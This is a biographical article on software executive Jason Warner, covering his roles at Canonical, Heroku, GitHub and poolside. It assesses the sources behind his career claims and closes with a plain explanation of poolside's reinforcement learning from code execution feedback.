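# Jason Warner: his career from Canonical and Heroku to GitHub and poolside

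## Early career, Canonical and Heroku, to 2017

Jason Warner is an American software executive. He ran engineering teams at Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, and at Heroku, a service for running web applications. He then led technology at GitHub, a service that stores software projects and their history so that many people can work on them, and stayed on after Microsoft bought it in 2018. After two years as an investor, he founded the AI company poolside with Eiso Kant in 2023. From 2010 on he worked on tools for programmers, and poolside set out to build AI that does much of the programming itself.

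Except for Cypress.io, the month-level dates in the table from Heroku on come from The Org's *Jason Warner*, an undated profile in an online directory of company staff. The Cypress.io date comes from the company's announcement, *Jason Warner, SVP of Technology at Github, Joins the Cypress.io Board* (Lanham, 2019). Most of the dates before Heroku rest on Warner's recollections. His GitHub titles follow the leadership pages that GitHub published between 2018 and 2020, because The Org lists him as chief technology officer from his first day. The biography published with his interview on the podcast Modern CTO gives his start at GitHub as June 2017, a month later than The Org does.

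| Organisation | Title or work | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | School placement, later IT specialist | About 1995 to 1999, with a break |
| MITRE | Flight simulators | Nine months in the late 1990s |
| Microcast | Title unknown | Late 1999 to November 2000 |
| Enron, Hartford division | Manager of a software team | About a year, probably from late 2000 |
| SBC | Title unknown | After Enron |
| Our Vacation Store | Title unknown | Before October 2010 |
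| The 41st Parameter | Second engineer, later head of engineering | Before October 2010 |
| Canonical | Ubuntu Desktop Manager, later also phone engineering | October 2010 to about spring 2014 |
| Heroku (owned by Salesforce) | Vice president of engineering | May 2014 to May 2017 |
| GitHub | Senior vice president of technology, then of engineering; chief technology officer by July 2020 | May or June 2017 to July 2021 |
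| Cypress.io | Board member | From May 2019 |
| Redpoint Ventures | Managing director | July 2021 to June 2023 |
| poolside | Co-founder and chief executive | From May 2023 |
| Bridgewater Associates | Board member | From October 2023 |

### First jobs

Warner has often described how he got into computing, and his accounts agree. In 2022 he told The Stack Overflow Podcast, in *How a very average programmer became GitHub's CTO*, that IBM had an office in the Connecticut town where he went to high school and got a tax break for taking on local students. His auto shop teacher told him to apply. He had no computer at home, and his job was to carry printers and computers around the building and connect them to the office network. He began to program there at 17 or 18, first in Basic and then in Lotus Notes, the office software that IBM used internally. He told Koetsier, in *CTO of GitHub Jason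 Warner*, that IBM promised him a job if he came back with a computer science degree.

He took the degree at Penn State. On Dare to Disrupt, a podcast about the university's alumni, he said he chose it for its engineering programme and because he could afford it. He first planned to study mechanical or aerospace engineering, but the early courses focused on bridges, and having internet connections in the dormitories led him to think that computers were the larger field. In about 1996 or 1997 he also found Linux there, a free operating system whose source code anyone may read and change. He tried it because he couldn't pay for software. He learned the programming language Python to take part in the community around it, which, he said when he was running poolside, still affects his life.

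After college he went back to IBM. He recalled in Oso's *Developer Den with Jason Warner* that his first real project was the website for the 2000 Sydney Olympics, where he worked on a system that let the public interact with athletes in the Olympic Village. Warner told Koetsier that he spent a year at IBM after college, but he said on the Stack Overflow podcast that he left high school in 1995 and joined a start-up in late 1999. A four-year degree would leave only a few months between college and the start-up. He had earned some college credits while still in high school, which may account for the difference.

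The start-up was Microcast, which streamed live sport, films and news over the internet about five years before YouTube. It failed in the dot-com crash, and Warner lost his job on the day before Thanksgiving in 2000. He looked for the biggest and most stable employer he could find, and chose a division of Enron in Hartford, Connecticut. Enron was an energy-trading company, much admired at the time, whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001.

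At Enron he managed a team for the first time, on a trading system for energy in the north-eastern United States, and could not work out how the company made money. He read everything he could find about it and concluded that he was not clever enough for the industry. He left for SBC, a telephone company, because he understood what a broadband line was. He came to think that his instinct about Enron had been right only seven or eight years later. He told Oso that he joined Enron "in 2000", which would mean the last five weeks of that year if the Thanksgiving date is correct. Elsewhere he said he stayed about twelve months, and he says he left before the collapse. These three statements are only just consistent, because Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001.

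Around this time he also took a master's degree in computer science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. He says he did it because employers on the east coast wanted credentials and he had free evenings.

His next long post was at The 41st Parameter, a start-up that sold protection against online-shopping fraud and account hijacking. Warner says he was its second engineer and eventually ran all of engineering. The Org's profile supports the later role, describing him as leading engineers there, but only Warner says he was the second engineer. He does not give a year in any of his accounts of the job.

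Published accounts of this period omit different jobs. The Org's profile lists SBC and Our Vacation Store but not IBM, MITRE or Enron. In his account on Dare to Disrupt, Warner went straight from Enron to The 41st Parameter, with no mention of SBC or Our Vacation Store. The Org also credits him with leading engineers at Microcast, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that he first managed people at Enron, his next employer. These discrepancies matter little for his later career, but they are a reason to treat the dates before 2010 as approximate.

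### Canonical and Ubuntu

Strictly speaking, Linux is only the core of an operating system. A distribution combines that core with a desktop, a browser, drivers and many other programs, most of them from separate volunteer projects, and its makers check that they work together. Ubuntu, first released in 2004, is one of the best-known distributions. Canonical's *Ubuntu phone press kit* describes the company as Ubuntu's commercial sponsor and the main seller of support for it. A new version comes out every six months and is numbered by year and month, so Ubuntu 11.04 came out in April 2011.

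In about mid-2011, Warner told the news site OMG! Ubuntu that he had started at "UDS-N", the summit in Orlando where developers planned Ubuntu 11.04. *A short summary of UDS-N* (Randal, 2010) described the summit on 1 November 2010, which puts his first week at the end of October, although the interviewer thought he had started in 2011. His title was Desktop Manager.

Warner joined Canonical just after Mark Shuttleworth, Ubuntu's founder, announced Unity, the company's own desktop interface. Unity would become the default in Ubuntu 11.04 on machines that could run it, and the rest would keep the older GNOME desktop. Warner's team had to ship the change, which many users disliked.

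He told OMG! Ubuntu that his job was to make sure the best possible Ubuntu came out every six months, which involved "advocacy, guidance, saying 'no'" and a lot of negotiation with outside projects. He also did the hiring. In *Want To Make LibreOffice In Ubuntu Rock?*, Bacon named Warner as the contact for questions about a job looking after the office software. Warner's first priority was polish. He argued that enthusiasts will look for a fix when they find a fault, while ordinary buyers will stop using the product. Shuttleworth wanted 200 million users within four years, and most of them would have been ordinary buyers.

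Warner called the desktop he had taken over "schizophrenic" because the five main applications in 11.04 used different programming languages and different toolkits for drawing windows. He thought this variety, which most Linux users then saw as a strength, kept the public away and made it harder for new developers to contribute. He wanted Canonical to offer outside developers one language, one framework and one way of distributing their programs. He also said that Microsoft had lost consumers and developers and was becoming irrelevant. Seven years later, Microsoft bought GitHub, which Warner was then helping to run.

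Warner's team produced the Ubuntu releases from 11.04 onwards. In *Jason Warner Interview About Ubuntu 12.04 Desktop* (Webster, 2011), he promised a more stable Unity in 12.04, a long-term-support release, which Canonical patches for years. In October 2012 he asked the desktop mailing list for topics for 13.04. *Blueprint workload*, a page on Launchpad, the site where Ubuntu's developers plan their work, lists more than a hundred specifications linked to him, including support for several monitors, test suites for LibreOffice and a number of improvements for games. These are plans, and a large share have the delivery status "Unknown", so the list is better evidence of what he was responsible for than of what he finished.

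Warner remembers what he called the "gold master" problem as the hardest. Once Canonical had pressed a disc, it lost control of that copy. Someone would install Ubuntu in a factory or a telephone company, leave it untouched for years, and still expect it to work and upgrade cleanly. He told Oso about a factory system running version 8.04 that had never been patched. His team had to plan upgrades for machines in that condition.

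In June 2013, Warner (2013), in *Default Browser Follow-up*, asked the Ubuntu community whether Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome, should replace Firefox as the default browser. He ruled out arguments about which browser had more features or was more "free". He wanted the browser that would best serve the ordinary user, judged by stability, familiarity and ease of use. Web developers' preferences could only break a tie. He said he leaned towards Chromium and asked for feedback either way. Ubuntu kept Firefox.

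By then his work had spread to phones. Canonical announced Ubuntu for phones in January 2013 and released a preview for developers in February, according to Canonical's *Rapid progress keeps development on target* (2013). Canonical wanted a single operating system for phones, PCs and servers, with a phone that became a full PC when docked. To win over manufacturers, it made the system run on the low-level hardware support software they already had for Android. Launchpad connects Warner with 2013 work on the phone system's push notifications, accessibility for touch gestures, and a way to update the whole system as one image.

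The first Ubuntu Phone handsets went on sale in Europe in 2015, after Warner had left Canonical. In April 2017, within about three years of Warner's departure, Shuttleworth ended the company's work on both the phone and Unity. They had been the two most visible products of Warner's years there, though Shuttleworth had made the choice to build them. Ubuntu went back to GNOME, and volunteers in the UBports project took over the phone software.

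Later biographies differ on the scope of his job at Canonical. GitHub said in April 2019 that he had overseen product engineering for Ubuntu Desktop and Ubuntu Phone, which agrees with the Launchpad record. A month later, Lanham mentioned only the desktop in a piece for Cypress.io. Unusual Ventures' *Former Github CTO Jason Warner on managing remote teams* (2022) calls him Canonical's "Head of Engineering". That title probably overstates his role, since Bacon, who worked with him there, recalled in *Jason Warner on GitHub and Leadership* (2019) that they were both members of an engineering management team. It is also unclear when he left. The last Launchpad item is labelled 1403, for March 2014, two months before the start date The Org gives for his job at Heroku.

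### Heroku

A web application needs a server to run on. Running one by hand means renting a machine, installing the programming language and a database, setting up the network, and repairing all of it when something breaks. Heroku handles these steps for developers. A developer sends it the code with a single command, and Heroku detects the language, fetches the libraries the code depends on, and builds a package that can run. It runs the package in one or more "dynos", isolated compartments on shared servers, and directs visitors to them. The developer can request more dynos if traffic grows, and can attach databases and other services as add-ons.

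The industry term for this is platform as a service. A guest from Heroku explained on Software Engineering Daily's *SED1802 Heroku* (2025) that it suits teams that would rather not employ specialists to run servers. Heroku also sold tools for use before release. A few months after Warner left, Software Engineering Daily's *SED386 Heroku CI* (2017) covered the company's product for continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of software each time someone changes the code.

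Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, has owned Heroku since 2011, according to *How to "Sustain Heroku"* by schneems (2026), a long-time employee. The fit was not obvious because Heroku was popular with start-ups, and Salesforce already had its own platform, Force.com, for larger companies. Fortune (2016) reported that executives eventually decided Heroku would be for applications used by a company's customers and Force.com for those used by its staff.

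Warner joined as vice president of engineering in the middle of this effort to bring Heroku to large companies. In February 2015 Salesforce (2015) announced Heroku Enterprise, an edition with more control and support for big customers. Private Spaces entered public testing that September. Ordinary Heroku applications shared machines with other customers' applications, which, according to Business Insider's *Salesforce just gave its developers a lot more control*, was fine for a start-up but less so for a large company with sensitive data. A Private Space gave one organisation its own separate copy of the platform, and Heroku said that creating one took a click and a couple of minutes. Warner was in charge of engineering when both products came out, but it is unclear which of the decisions behind them were his.

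He described the job in interviews after he left. He told Oso that the number of requests Heroku handled each hour was "mind-boggling", but that the hardest problem was abuse. Heroku offered some dynos free, and people used them to flood other services with traffic. During German school holidays, his team saw a rise in free accounts, which pupils were using to knock out their friends' game servers. Others mined cryptocurrency and hid it by running half of the process in one place and half in another.

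The management habits he later taught to founders also go back to these years, since The 41st Parameter, Canonical and Heroku all had remote staff, according to Unusual Ventures. He wanted people to record every decision at a permanent web address, so that a colleague waking up in another country would not have to scroll through a chat to find out what had happened. He also insisted that teammates share at least four working hours, and in 2020 he gave a group spread across London, the United States, Australia and New Zealand as an example of what fails. His own desktop team at Canonical had been spread across all of those places, and he himself had lived near Adelaide. In 2011 he told OMG! Ubuntu that the best part of his day was waking up to see what the others had changed overnight. Experience may have changed his mind, or a team that assembles open-source software may tolerate time-zone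 delays better than most.

After leaving Heroku, Warner still called it one of the most "magical" systems he had known, but he had a low opinion of the main business of its owner, Salesforce. In 2020 he told Koetsier that Salesforce's products served to lock customers in. On Changelog's *Leading GitHub to a $7.5 billion acquisition* he said that, while still at Heroku, he had drawn up a plan for Salesforce to buy GitHub and combine the two. Nothing came of the plan, and his account is the only evidence for it. He kept revising it in a notebook through a long series of job interviews with GitHub, and moved there in mid-2017.

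## GitHub, 2017 to 2021, before and after the Microsoft acquisition

When Warner arrived in mid-2017, GitHub was the world's most widely used code host, but its product had barely changed for several years. GitHub works with Git, a program that records every change to a set of files. A programmer can copy someone else's project on GitHub, change it, and send the owner a "pull request", a proposal to merge the change. Other people can comment on the proposal before the owner decides. Companies paid to use the same tools on private code.

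According to Built to Adapt, a podcast recorded at a software conference in 2017, GitHub hosted 67 million projects, up from 10 million in 2013. Chris Wanstrath, GitHub's co-founder and chief executive, said in August 2017 that the company had nearly 700 staff, more than 20 million registered users and over $200 million a year in recurring revenue, according to The Register's *GitHub's CEO resigns. Again. Without scandal, after fixing messes* (2017).

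Warner blamed GitHub's slow product development on the company's structure. GitHub had been proud of being "flat", with engineers largely choosing their own work. He told Changelog that this had helped at first, but had then kept GitHub from releasing anything meaningful for three or four years. People inside the company also disagreed about its direction. Some wanted a GitHub for lawyers or for doctors, which Warner opposed because, he told Koetsier, GitHub understood neither group.

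Wanstrath gave those figures in the statement announcing his departure. He would stay until the company found a successor, then become executive chairman. He had previously left the job in 2012 and returned in 2014, according to Business Insider's *GitHub's CEO is stepping down for the second time*. Warner had been at GitHub for two or three months when Wanstrath announced his departure, and says he took the job without knowing that Wanstrath would leave. Warner later described Wanstrath as absent from the business during the search, although Wanstrath had promised in his statement to remain in charge and work closely with the board. GitHub still had not found a successor when Microsoft agreed to buy the company in June 2018.

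### Titles and duties

Records from the time list Warner as a senior vice president at GitHub, although many biographies call him its chief technology officer (CTO) from 2017, as he did himself on Dare to Disrupt in 2024. Built to Adapt introduced him in 2017 as senior vice president of technology. GitHub's public list of executives, *Our leadership*, gave the same title in June 2018, the month of the Microsoft agreement. In April 2019 GitHub listed him as senior vice president of engineering, but Lanham in May and Bacon in November of that year still used the older title.

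Warner became CTO in about February 2020. In a Changelog interview published on 18 May 2020, he said he had officially moved into the role about three months earlier. GitHub listed him as CTO that same week, and so did *Direct Line with Jason Warner, GitHub CTO* (2020), an August interview by Microsoft's venture fund, M12. Warner explained the confusion on Modern CTO, saying that senior vice president of technology had also meant CTO at GitHub. CTO fairly describes the work he did as senior vice president, but it wasn't his title then.

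His account of which departments he ran has grown over time. In June 2018, GitHub listed engineering, product, product design and security under him. In 2020 he added support, infrastructure and data, which could easily have been part of those four, and said he had also briefly handled partnerships and acquisitions. By 2024 he also included marketing and human resources, and he told Dare to Disrupt that finance and sales were the only functions he never ran.

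The last additions are doubtful. In June 2018 Julio Avalos, GitHub's chief strategy officer and general counsel, was in charge of marketing, personnel and strategic partnerships. Warner told Changelog in 2020 that somebody else ran marketing. He may have covered for a vacancy during his first year. But his statement that he, the head of sales and the chief financial officer were "running everything" leaves out Avalos, who also worked with the board on the company's direction.

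### Deployment before CI

Before software reaches users, programmers write the code, a continuous integration (CI) system builds and tests it, another tool packages it, and someone deploys it to the servers where customers will use it. GitHub covered the first stage. CI was the obvious next one, and many GitHub users were asking for it. GitLab, a rival code host, already included it.

Warner decided against it for two reasons, one of which was cost. Every build occupies a computer, sometimes for a long time, and GitHub would have paid for that time whenever a customer changed some code. He told Changelog the company could not afford it.

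His other reason was Amazon, which he considered the only existential threat to an independent GitHub. Amazon rented out the servers on which much of the world's software ran, so it already held the last stage and could work backwards towards the code. Warner told Koetsier that in 2017 Microsoft's cloud service Azure was still much weaker and Google hardly counted. Adding CI would have moved GitHub one step forward and left everything from there to deployment open to Amazon, so he chose to start at deployment. He argued that once GitHub had a product there, customers and competitors would regard the stages in between as GitHub's too, and it could fill them in later.

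The argument makes sense as a way to choose between two projects when GitHub couldn't do both. The threat is harder to judge. By 2017 Amazon already sold a code host, a build service and a deployment service, and they had not drawn large numbers of programmers away from GitHub. Warner's fear seems to have started at Heroku. When Amazon bought Cloud9, a browser-based code editor, he thought Amazon would own the next fifty years of software development, as he recalled in 2021 on Screaming in the Cloud's *What GitHub Can Give to Microsoft with Jason Warner*. He added that this didn't happen, and that he and his colleagues had perhaps been wrong.

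This decision led to GitHub Actions. A user adds a small file to a project, and the file names an event, such as a change to the code, and the steps GitHub should run when it happens, such as testing or deploying the code. A team of about ten people in different places began the work and wrote the first prototype during two weeks together in Nashville. The original version handled short tasks, which kept the cost down, and Warner said keen users could build a rough form of CI from it.

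GitHub announced Actions in October 2018 and added full CI to it in August 2019. So it largely postponed CI rather than skipping it, and by the time it built CI, it belonged to Microsoft, which had its own data centres and far more money. GitHub still followed Warner's order of work, since CI arrived as one use of a general system for automating software work. It is impossible to say whether an independent GitHub could have waited so long.

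### The sale to Microsoft

Warner says he planned for an acquisition offer before he joined GitHub. In his notebook on the company, he wrote "get acquisition offer", circled it several times, and set June 2019 as the target. He told Changelog that he wanted a serious bid at full value, whether or not GitHub accepted it.

Warner met the most senior executives of the large cloud companies through GitHub Launch, a planned partnership between GitHub and all of them that was never released. He told Screaming in the Cloud that he brought figures on the data flowing between GitHub and each cloud, and could show the companies how they ranked against one another. He wanted them to see that GitHub knew its own worth, and he watched how they reacted. He had preferred Microsoft as a buyer from the start, because he thought the others would absorb GitHub too quickly. A conversation with Nat Friedman,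 then at Microsoft, settled his choice.

Warner says the offer came in the first week of April 2018. Microsoft announced on 4 June that it would pay $7.5 billion in shares, and the sale closed on 26 October. Warner says the announcement fell on his first anniversary at GitHub, which supports a start date in June 2017 rather than May, the date in The Org's profile. He remembered "almost exactly nine months" between the offer and the closing, but it was less than seven.

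Warner has given more than one explanation of why Microsoft bought GitHub. When Changelog asked if leaving out CI had been wise, he answered, "Yes. It got us acquired." He said the plan to reach all the way to deployment had proved to the cloud companies that GitHub understood its position. Four years later he told Dare to Disrupt that GitHub "got acquired" through the success of Actions, Packages and other products, including an early version of Copilot, its AI programming assistant. That can't be right as stated, because GitHub had released none of these products when Microsoft made its offer, so Microsoft could have seen at most plans and prototypes.

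Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave three reasons for the deal when he announced it. Microsoft wanted to serve developers at every stage from the first idea to deployment in the cloud, use its sales force to get more large companies onto GitHub, and bring its own developer tools to new audiences. Wanstrath, speaking for GitHub, pointed to Microsoft's scale, tools and cloud. Nadella's first reason is very close to what Warner says he was pitching. The other two depend on GitHub's very large number of users, most of whom joined before Warner did.

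Neither man mentioned CI or credited Warner, though such announcements rarely include that much detail. Warner calls himself the "primary driver" of the sale, but the only source for this is Warner himself. He plausibly did much of the early persuading, since he ran product and engineering and says he was one of two executives the deal required to stay. But the board made the decision, and Warner says he learned that GitHub had signed the letter of intent when the board called to tell him.

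Warner says his one hard rule during the negotiations was that GitHub would not get a button for deploying straight to Azure, since Azure would have to earn that business. In 2021 he said that if he could do it again, he would keep GitHub independent for another year. People had started saying that Microsoft fixed GitHub, and he thought the staff who had begun the work before the sale deserved more of the credit.

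### The October 2018 outage

Five days before the sale closed, GitHub had an outage that lasted a full day. GitHub published its *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) on 30 October. InfoQ's *GitHub Incident Analysis Shows How to Improve Service Reliability* (2018) and Plushcap's *October 21 post-incident analysis*, an entry in an index of company blogs, both credit the analysis to Warner.

GitHub kept most of its data other than the code itself, including pull requests, bug reports and logins, in large databases. Each database had one primary machine that accepted changes and up to dozens of replicas that copied the primary and handled most reads. A program called Orchestrator monitored the machines and, if a primary became unreachable, promoted another machine to replace it.

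At 22:52 UTC on 21 October, maintenance work on failing optical equipment cut the connection between GitHub's main data centre on the US East Coast and its network hub there. The connection came back after 43 seconds, but by then copies of Orchestrator elsewhere had determined by majority vote that the main data centre was down and had begun promoting machines on the West Coast. GitHub's applications then started sending new changes to the West Coast. The eastern databases still held a few seconds of changes that had never been copied there, so each coast had records that the other lacked, and switching back would have destroyed data.

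The engineers chose to protect the data and accept a longer outage. Most of the applications still ran in the east and could not handle the delay in reaching a database across the continent, so the site was unusable for many people. The team also paused webhooks, the automatic messages that tell other services about events on GitHub, and stopped building the websites it hosts for users. They then restored several terabytes of data from backups, which took hours.

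At 06:51 the next morning they expected to need about two more hours, but they needed more than nine. As Europe and then America started work, the extra traffic slowed the replicas that were still catching up, so users kept seeing old information. The databases returned to their normal arrangement at 16:24. GitHub still had to work through more than five million webhook events and 80,000 website builds, and about 200,000 of the webhook messages expired before it could deliver them. It declared the site healthy at 23:03, after 24 hours and 11 minutes.

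GitHub said it had lost no user data, though staff were still reconciling the stranded changes by hand, including 954 in one of the busiest databases.

According to the analysis, the network fault was only part of the cause. Orchestrator had behaved as GitHub had configured it, but the applications could not work with the arrangement it created, and nobody had tested that case. GitHub promised to stop Orchestrator from promoting machines across regions, speed up a project to run the site from several data centres at once, and start causing failures deliberately to find such problems early. All of this was Warner's responsibility. Two years later he still described the infrastructure team as "world-class". The recovery does show a careful team, but the mistake that turned a 43-second network fault into a day of disruption was also in infrastructure.

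### The Office of the CTO

Friedman became GitHub's chief executive when the sale closed, and Warner's job shrank in stages. Shanku Niyogi joined in January 2019 to lead the product team (GitHub, 2019), which left Warner with engineering and security. By May 2020, Keith Ballinger, who had worked at Microsoft, ran engineering, and Erica Brescia, the chief operating officer, ran support. Warner now had a small group called the Office of the CTO. He told Modern CTO that it was modelled on similar offices at Microsoft.

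Warner sorted GitHub's plans into three "horizons". Horizon 1 was the coming year, in which nearly everything should succeed. Horizon 2 was less certain, and he expected to be right about 75% to 85% of the time. His office worked only on Horizon 3, three or more years ahead, where he thought a success rate of 20% to 25% was about right. A Horizon 3 idea had to be able to change software for almost everyone at once. He compared a good one to a company that an investor might expect to be worth $10 billion.

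Warner gave Changelog an example, meant only as an illustration, of software that fails after its release. Large companies keep a rota of engineers to call when this happens, but the person on duty may know nothing about the fault. GitHub already had records of who had written each piece of code and which tests it had passed, so it might be able to isolate the faulty part automatically and call its author.

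It was a large change for someone who had run most of GitHub's technical staff. Warner said he liked the new job and that it gave him "room to play". He later said that an executive has no right to be angry when a new owner takes a company in another direction. The office's results are hard to trace. In late 2020 he told Modern CTO that GitHub's current releases still came from plans he had drawn up in his previous job, and the original Actions, which he cited as a success of Horizon 3 thinking, predated the office.

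### Credit for the products

Biographies of Warner usually credit him with four products in particular.

| Product | What it does | First public version | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Runs automated steps such as testing and deployment | October 2018 | November 2019 |
| Packages | Stores finished software components for reuse | May 2019 | November 2019 |
| Codespaces | Runs a programmer's working environment on a remote computer | May 2020 | August 2021, for organisations |
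| Copilot | Suggests code as a programmer types | June 2021 | June 2022 |

Warner's claim to credit for Actions is the best supported, because he ran both product and engineering when his staff conceived and announced it. His claim to Packages is similar, except that Niyogi had taken over product by the time it appeared. Warner also started GitHub's security alerts soon after he arrived. The response was lukewarm, and he said GitHub had more success after it bought Semmle, which made tools for finding flaws in code.

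Codespaces owes much to Microsoft. GitHub had experimented with online editors before the sale but found them too hard to build. After the sale, GitHub could use the work of the Microsoft team behind VS Code, a popular code editor. Warner gave much of the credit for Codespaces to GitHub's head of product design, who insisted that it work on his iPad.

Copilot is the most famous of the four, and Warner's part in it is the least clear. The biography published with his Dare to Disrupt interview credits him with "incubating" it, and others say he "oversaw" it. In the interview, he said at one point that Copilot came after the acquisition, and at another that the "very very very first version" was in development before the acquisition. The Copilot that GitHub released used an OpenAI model descended from GPT-3, which did not exist until 2020, so whatever GitHub had in 2018 must have been something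 else. He may have meant his general plan to add AI to GitHub, for which he had tried to buy Eiso Kant's company.

Oege de Moor, the founder of Semmle, led the small group of researchers and engineers who built Copilot, and Alex Graveley was its chief architect. When Thomas Dohmke, GitHub's chief product officer, became chief executive in November 2021, he credited "our teams" for Codespaces and Copilot without naming anyone, according to Tech Observer's *GitHub elevates Thomas Dohmke as new CEO*.

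"Incubating" is defensible if it means that Warner encouraged this kind of work as a senior executive, since his office existed to pursue long-term, speculative projects like Copilot. "Oversaw" suggests that the team reported to him, and there is little evidence for that beyond the biographies. He left for Redpoint Ventures in July 2021, within weeks of the preview and almost a year before Copilot went on general sale.

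## From venture capital to poolside, and what he says about AI

Warner joined Redpoint Ventures, a venture capital firm, as a managing director in July 2021. According to Trusted Insight, he joined to work on the firm's new $725 million growth fund and look for start-ups in open-source software, developer tools and infrastructure, and perhaps in financial technology and cryptocurrency. Bridgewater's website dates the job to 2020 to 2022, which can't be right, because he was at GitHub until July 2021, told an interviewer in February 2022 that he had been at Redpoint for seven months, and did not step back from investing until May 2023. The same page lists him as joining Bridgewater's board in January 2024, but he told the podcast SuperDataScience that he joined late in 2023.

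Warner said on The Stack Overflow Podcast that most venture capitalists did not understand the technology they were paying for, and that founders deserved better. In *How a $725M VC Judges Your Engineering Team*, Warner (2022) said he asked whether a company's engineers knew why they had made their technical choices and what they had given up. He thought a start-up with few users and a system built for tens of millions had "lost the plot". For products that developers adopt on their own, he looked first at sign-ups, then at usage, and then at revenue, which he thought lagged behind the other two. He wanted a chief technology officer who could recognise and motivate world-class engineers, even if that person was not one.

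By mid-2022 he had led one investment, in Alchemy, which sells tools for building blockchain applications. Redpoint first invested in Alchemy in its Series C round in 2021. Andreessen Horowitz led that $250 million round, according to Fenwick, Alchemy's law firm, so Warner led only Redpoint's part of the deal. He called Alchemy the Amazon Web Services of crypto. A few months later he said that 90% of the crypto projects funded in the previous two years were garbage, apparently not including Alchemy. He also mentioned Cribl and Ramp as recent investments by Redpoint, not his own.

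### The founding of poolside

Warner met Eiso Kant in 2017, when he tried to buy Kant's company to supply the AI inside GitHub. Warner does not name the company when he tells the story, but it was almost certainly source{d}. Kant ran it from 2016 to 2019, according to RAISE Summit's *Eiso Kant*, and Inovia's *Eiso Kant biography* describes it as the world's first company dedicated to applying AI to code. Kant's engineering-analytics company, Athenian, came later.

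In *AGI*, a conference talk (Kant and Warner, 2025), Warner recalled that Kant already had working code completion in 2017. It ran on LSTMs, a type of neural network that was common before the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Kant turned the offer down, but during the negotiations he and Warner talked at length about what neural networks would mean for the world, and they became friends.

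They later recorded a podcast together, Developing Leadership. Newcomer (2023) reported in *Former GitHub CTO Jason Warner Raises $26 Million for Foundation Model Code* that they came up with poolside while making it. In his 2025 talk, Warner put more weight on the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which made them ask whether to "jump back in". Kant at first said no and that they should learn to paint and sail. The two accounts are compatible, since the podcast gave them a reason to keep talking.

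*poolside's journey to AGI*, a company post signed by both men, Wang, Zinov and colleagues, dates the founding to April 2023. The Org lists Warner as chief executive from the following month. On 24 May, Newcomer reported a $26 million seed round, including $20 million from Redpoint.

Redpoint was not a neutral judge of poolside, since Warner was one of its managing directors and says he incubated the company there. Erica Brescia, who took the board seat for Redpoint, had been GitHub's chief operating officer while Warner worked there. She told SaaStr's *Doubling Down* that she couldn't imagine a better or more experienced team. She had seen Warner's work up close, so her opinion carries some weight, but the round is better evidence of her confidence in him than of the technical idea's merits.

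Warner told Newcomer that the only competitor he thought about was OpenAI. He was aiming for a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. He described GitHub Copilot as an "interface" and poolside as a "subsystem", and thought Copilot might one day be a customer.

He has explained the company's name in two ways. When the host of SuperDataScience guessed that it meant a developer relaxing by a pool while AI wrote the code, Warner said the guess was "dead on". Later in 2024 he told Dare to Disrupt that the founders had wanted to call it Snowball, but a cloud company already had a product with that name. They were then negotiating with another cloud company, which might have taken 49% of poolside in return for computing power. Its executives did not want their own AI team to overhear, so they suggested talking by the pool.

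### Why software

Warner believes that software is the best route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), but he does not always mean the same thing by AGI. In 2023 he told Newcomer that poolside was pursuing "narrow AGI through software and code", which is nearly a contradiction. In 2025 he said that poolside existed to close the gap between AI models and human intelligence. In a statement on Inovia's page about him, he predicts that AI will pass human level in software development before any other broad capability. These statements are compatible if software is the first stage and everything else comes later.

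He explained his reasoning to SuperDataScience in early 2024. Writing software requires a person to plan, reason, and keep a large system in mind while changing one part of it, so a machine that did this well would already have several of the abilities that AGI requires. Software is also unusually good training material because there is a huge amount of it and a computer can check whether it compiles and passes its tests, whereas a poem needs a human judge. Mathematics and physics are at least as strict, he said, but offer far less data.

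Warner cited AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves hard geometry problems by combining a language model with a program for logical deduction. He took it as a sign that language models get further with something structured to work with. He also thought the current wave of language models probably would not reach AGI by themselves, and that they would become one part of a different design.

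The argument was partly commercial. Companies pay well for software, so poolside could fund its pursuit of AGI from sales and depend less on billions from a larger company.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the web mostly holds finished work, such as programs and textbooks, without the thinking that produced it, and that the supply of good material is limited. They say reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, can produce new material indefinitely. They compare web text to fossil fuel and the results of trial and error to renewable energy. They also want models to practise on ordinary text by trying out lines of thought that might explain it, which would extend the method beyond code.

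They argue that a model that can reason in words can transfer what it has learned to other kinds of work, because it already has a picture of objects, causes and context. In their view, learning to handle images or control a robot is then largely a matter of translation. They offer no measurements to support this.

In May 2025, Warner and Kant appeared on the Chain of Thought episode *First Code, Then AGI*, their first podcast together since founding poolside. They argued that most AGI efforts had skipped the step of specialisation. They expected reinforcement learning and synthetic training data to help expand software's reach a thousandfold. They also argued that AI should be judged by how it performs on systems where mistakes have serious consequences, not by flashy demonstrations.

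Warner's case for a specialist company depends on resources being scarce. In 2024 he told AI Native Dev's *From building CoPilot as GitHub CTO to building a code foundation model* that with unlimited computing power, energy and data, everyone would build a general-purpose model. Because all of these are limited, he expected a company that used them on one field to do better in it. Poolside trained on equal parts code and ordinary language, and he didn't mind if the model got worse at butterfly anatomy. On SuperDataScience he compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to a family saloon that developers had fitted with a tow hitch because they had nothing better, and poolside's model to the first truck.

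### How RLCEF works

A language model starts by learning to predict the next piece of text. This teaches it what code usually looks like, but gives it no direct feedback on whether the code works. To address this, poolside uses reinforcement learning from code execution feedback (RLCEF), which nearly half of its staff worked on in 2024. The process works roughly as follows.

1. Poolside sets aside good open-source projects from the initial training data. Warner put the number at about 50,000 in early 2024, and Contrary Research later gave it as more than 500,000.
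2. It makes the recorded versions of each project runnable. Each task then has a description of a problem in plain language, the code, and a set of tests.
3. The model reads the problem and writes code to solve it.
4. A sealed-off computing environment builds and runs that code. According to Contrary Research, the scoring covers whether the code compiles, passes its tests, runs efficiently and is secure.
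5. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write code like the attempts that scored well.

To see how the last step can work, suppose a calendar program wrongly lists 2 January 2025 before 30 December 2024, and the model makes eight attempts to fix it. Two pass the tests and score 1 each, and six fail and score 0, so the average score is 0.25. A common method subtracts that average from each score, which gives the two successes +0.75 each and the six failures −0.25 each. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. Over many tasks, the model gets better at writing code that passes the tests.

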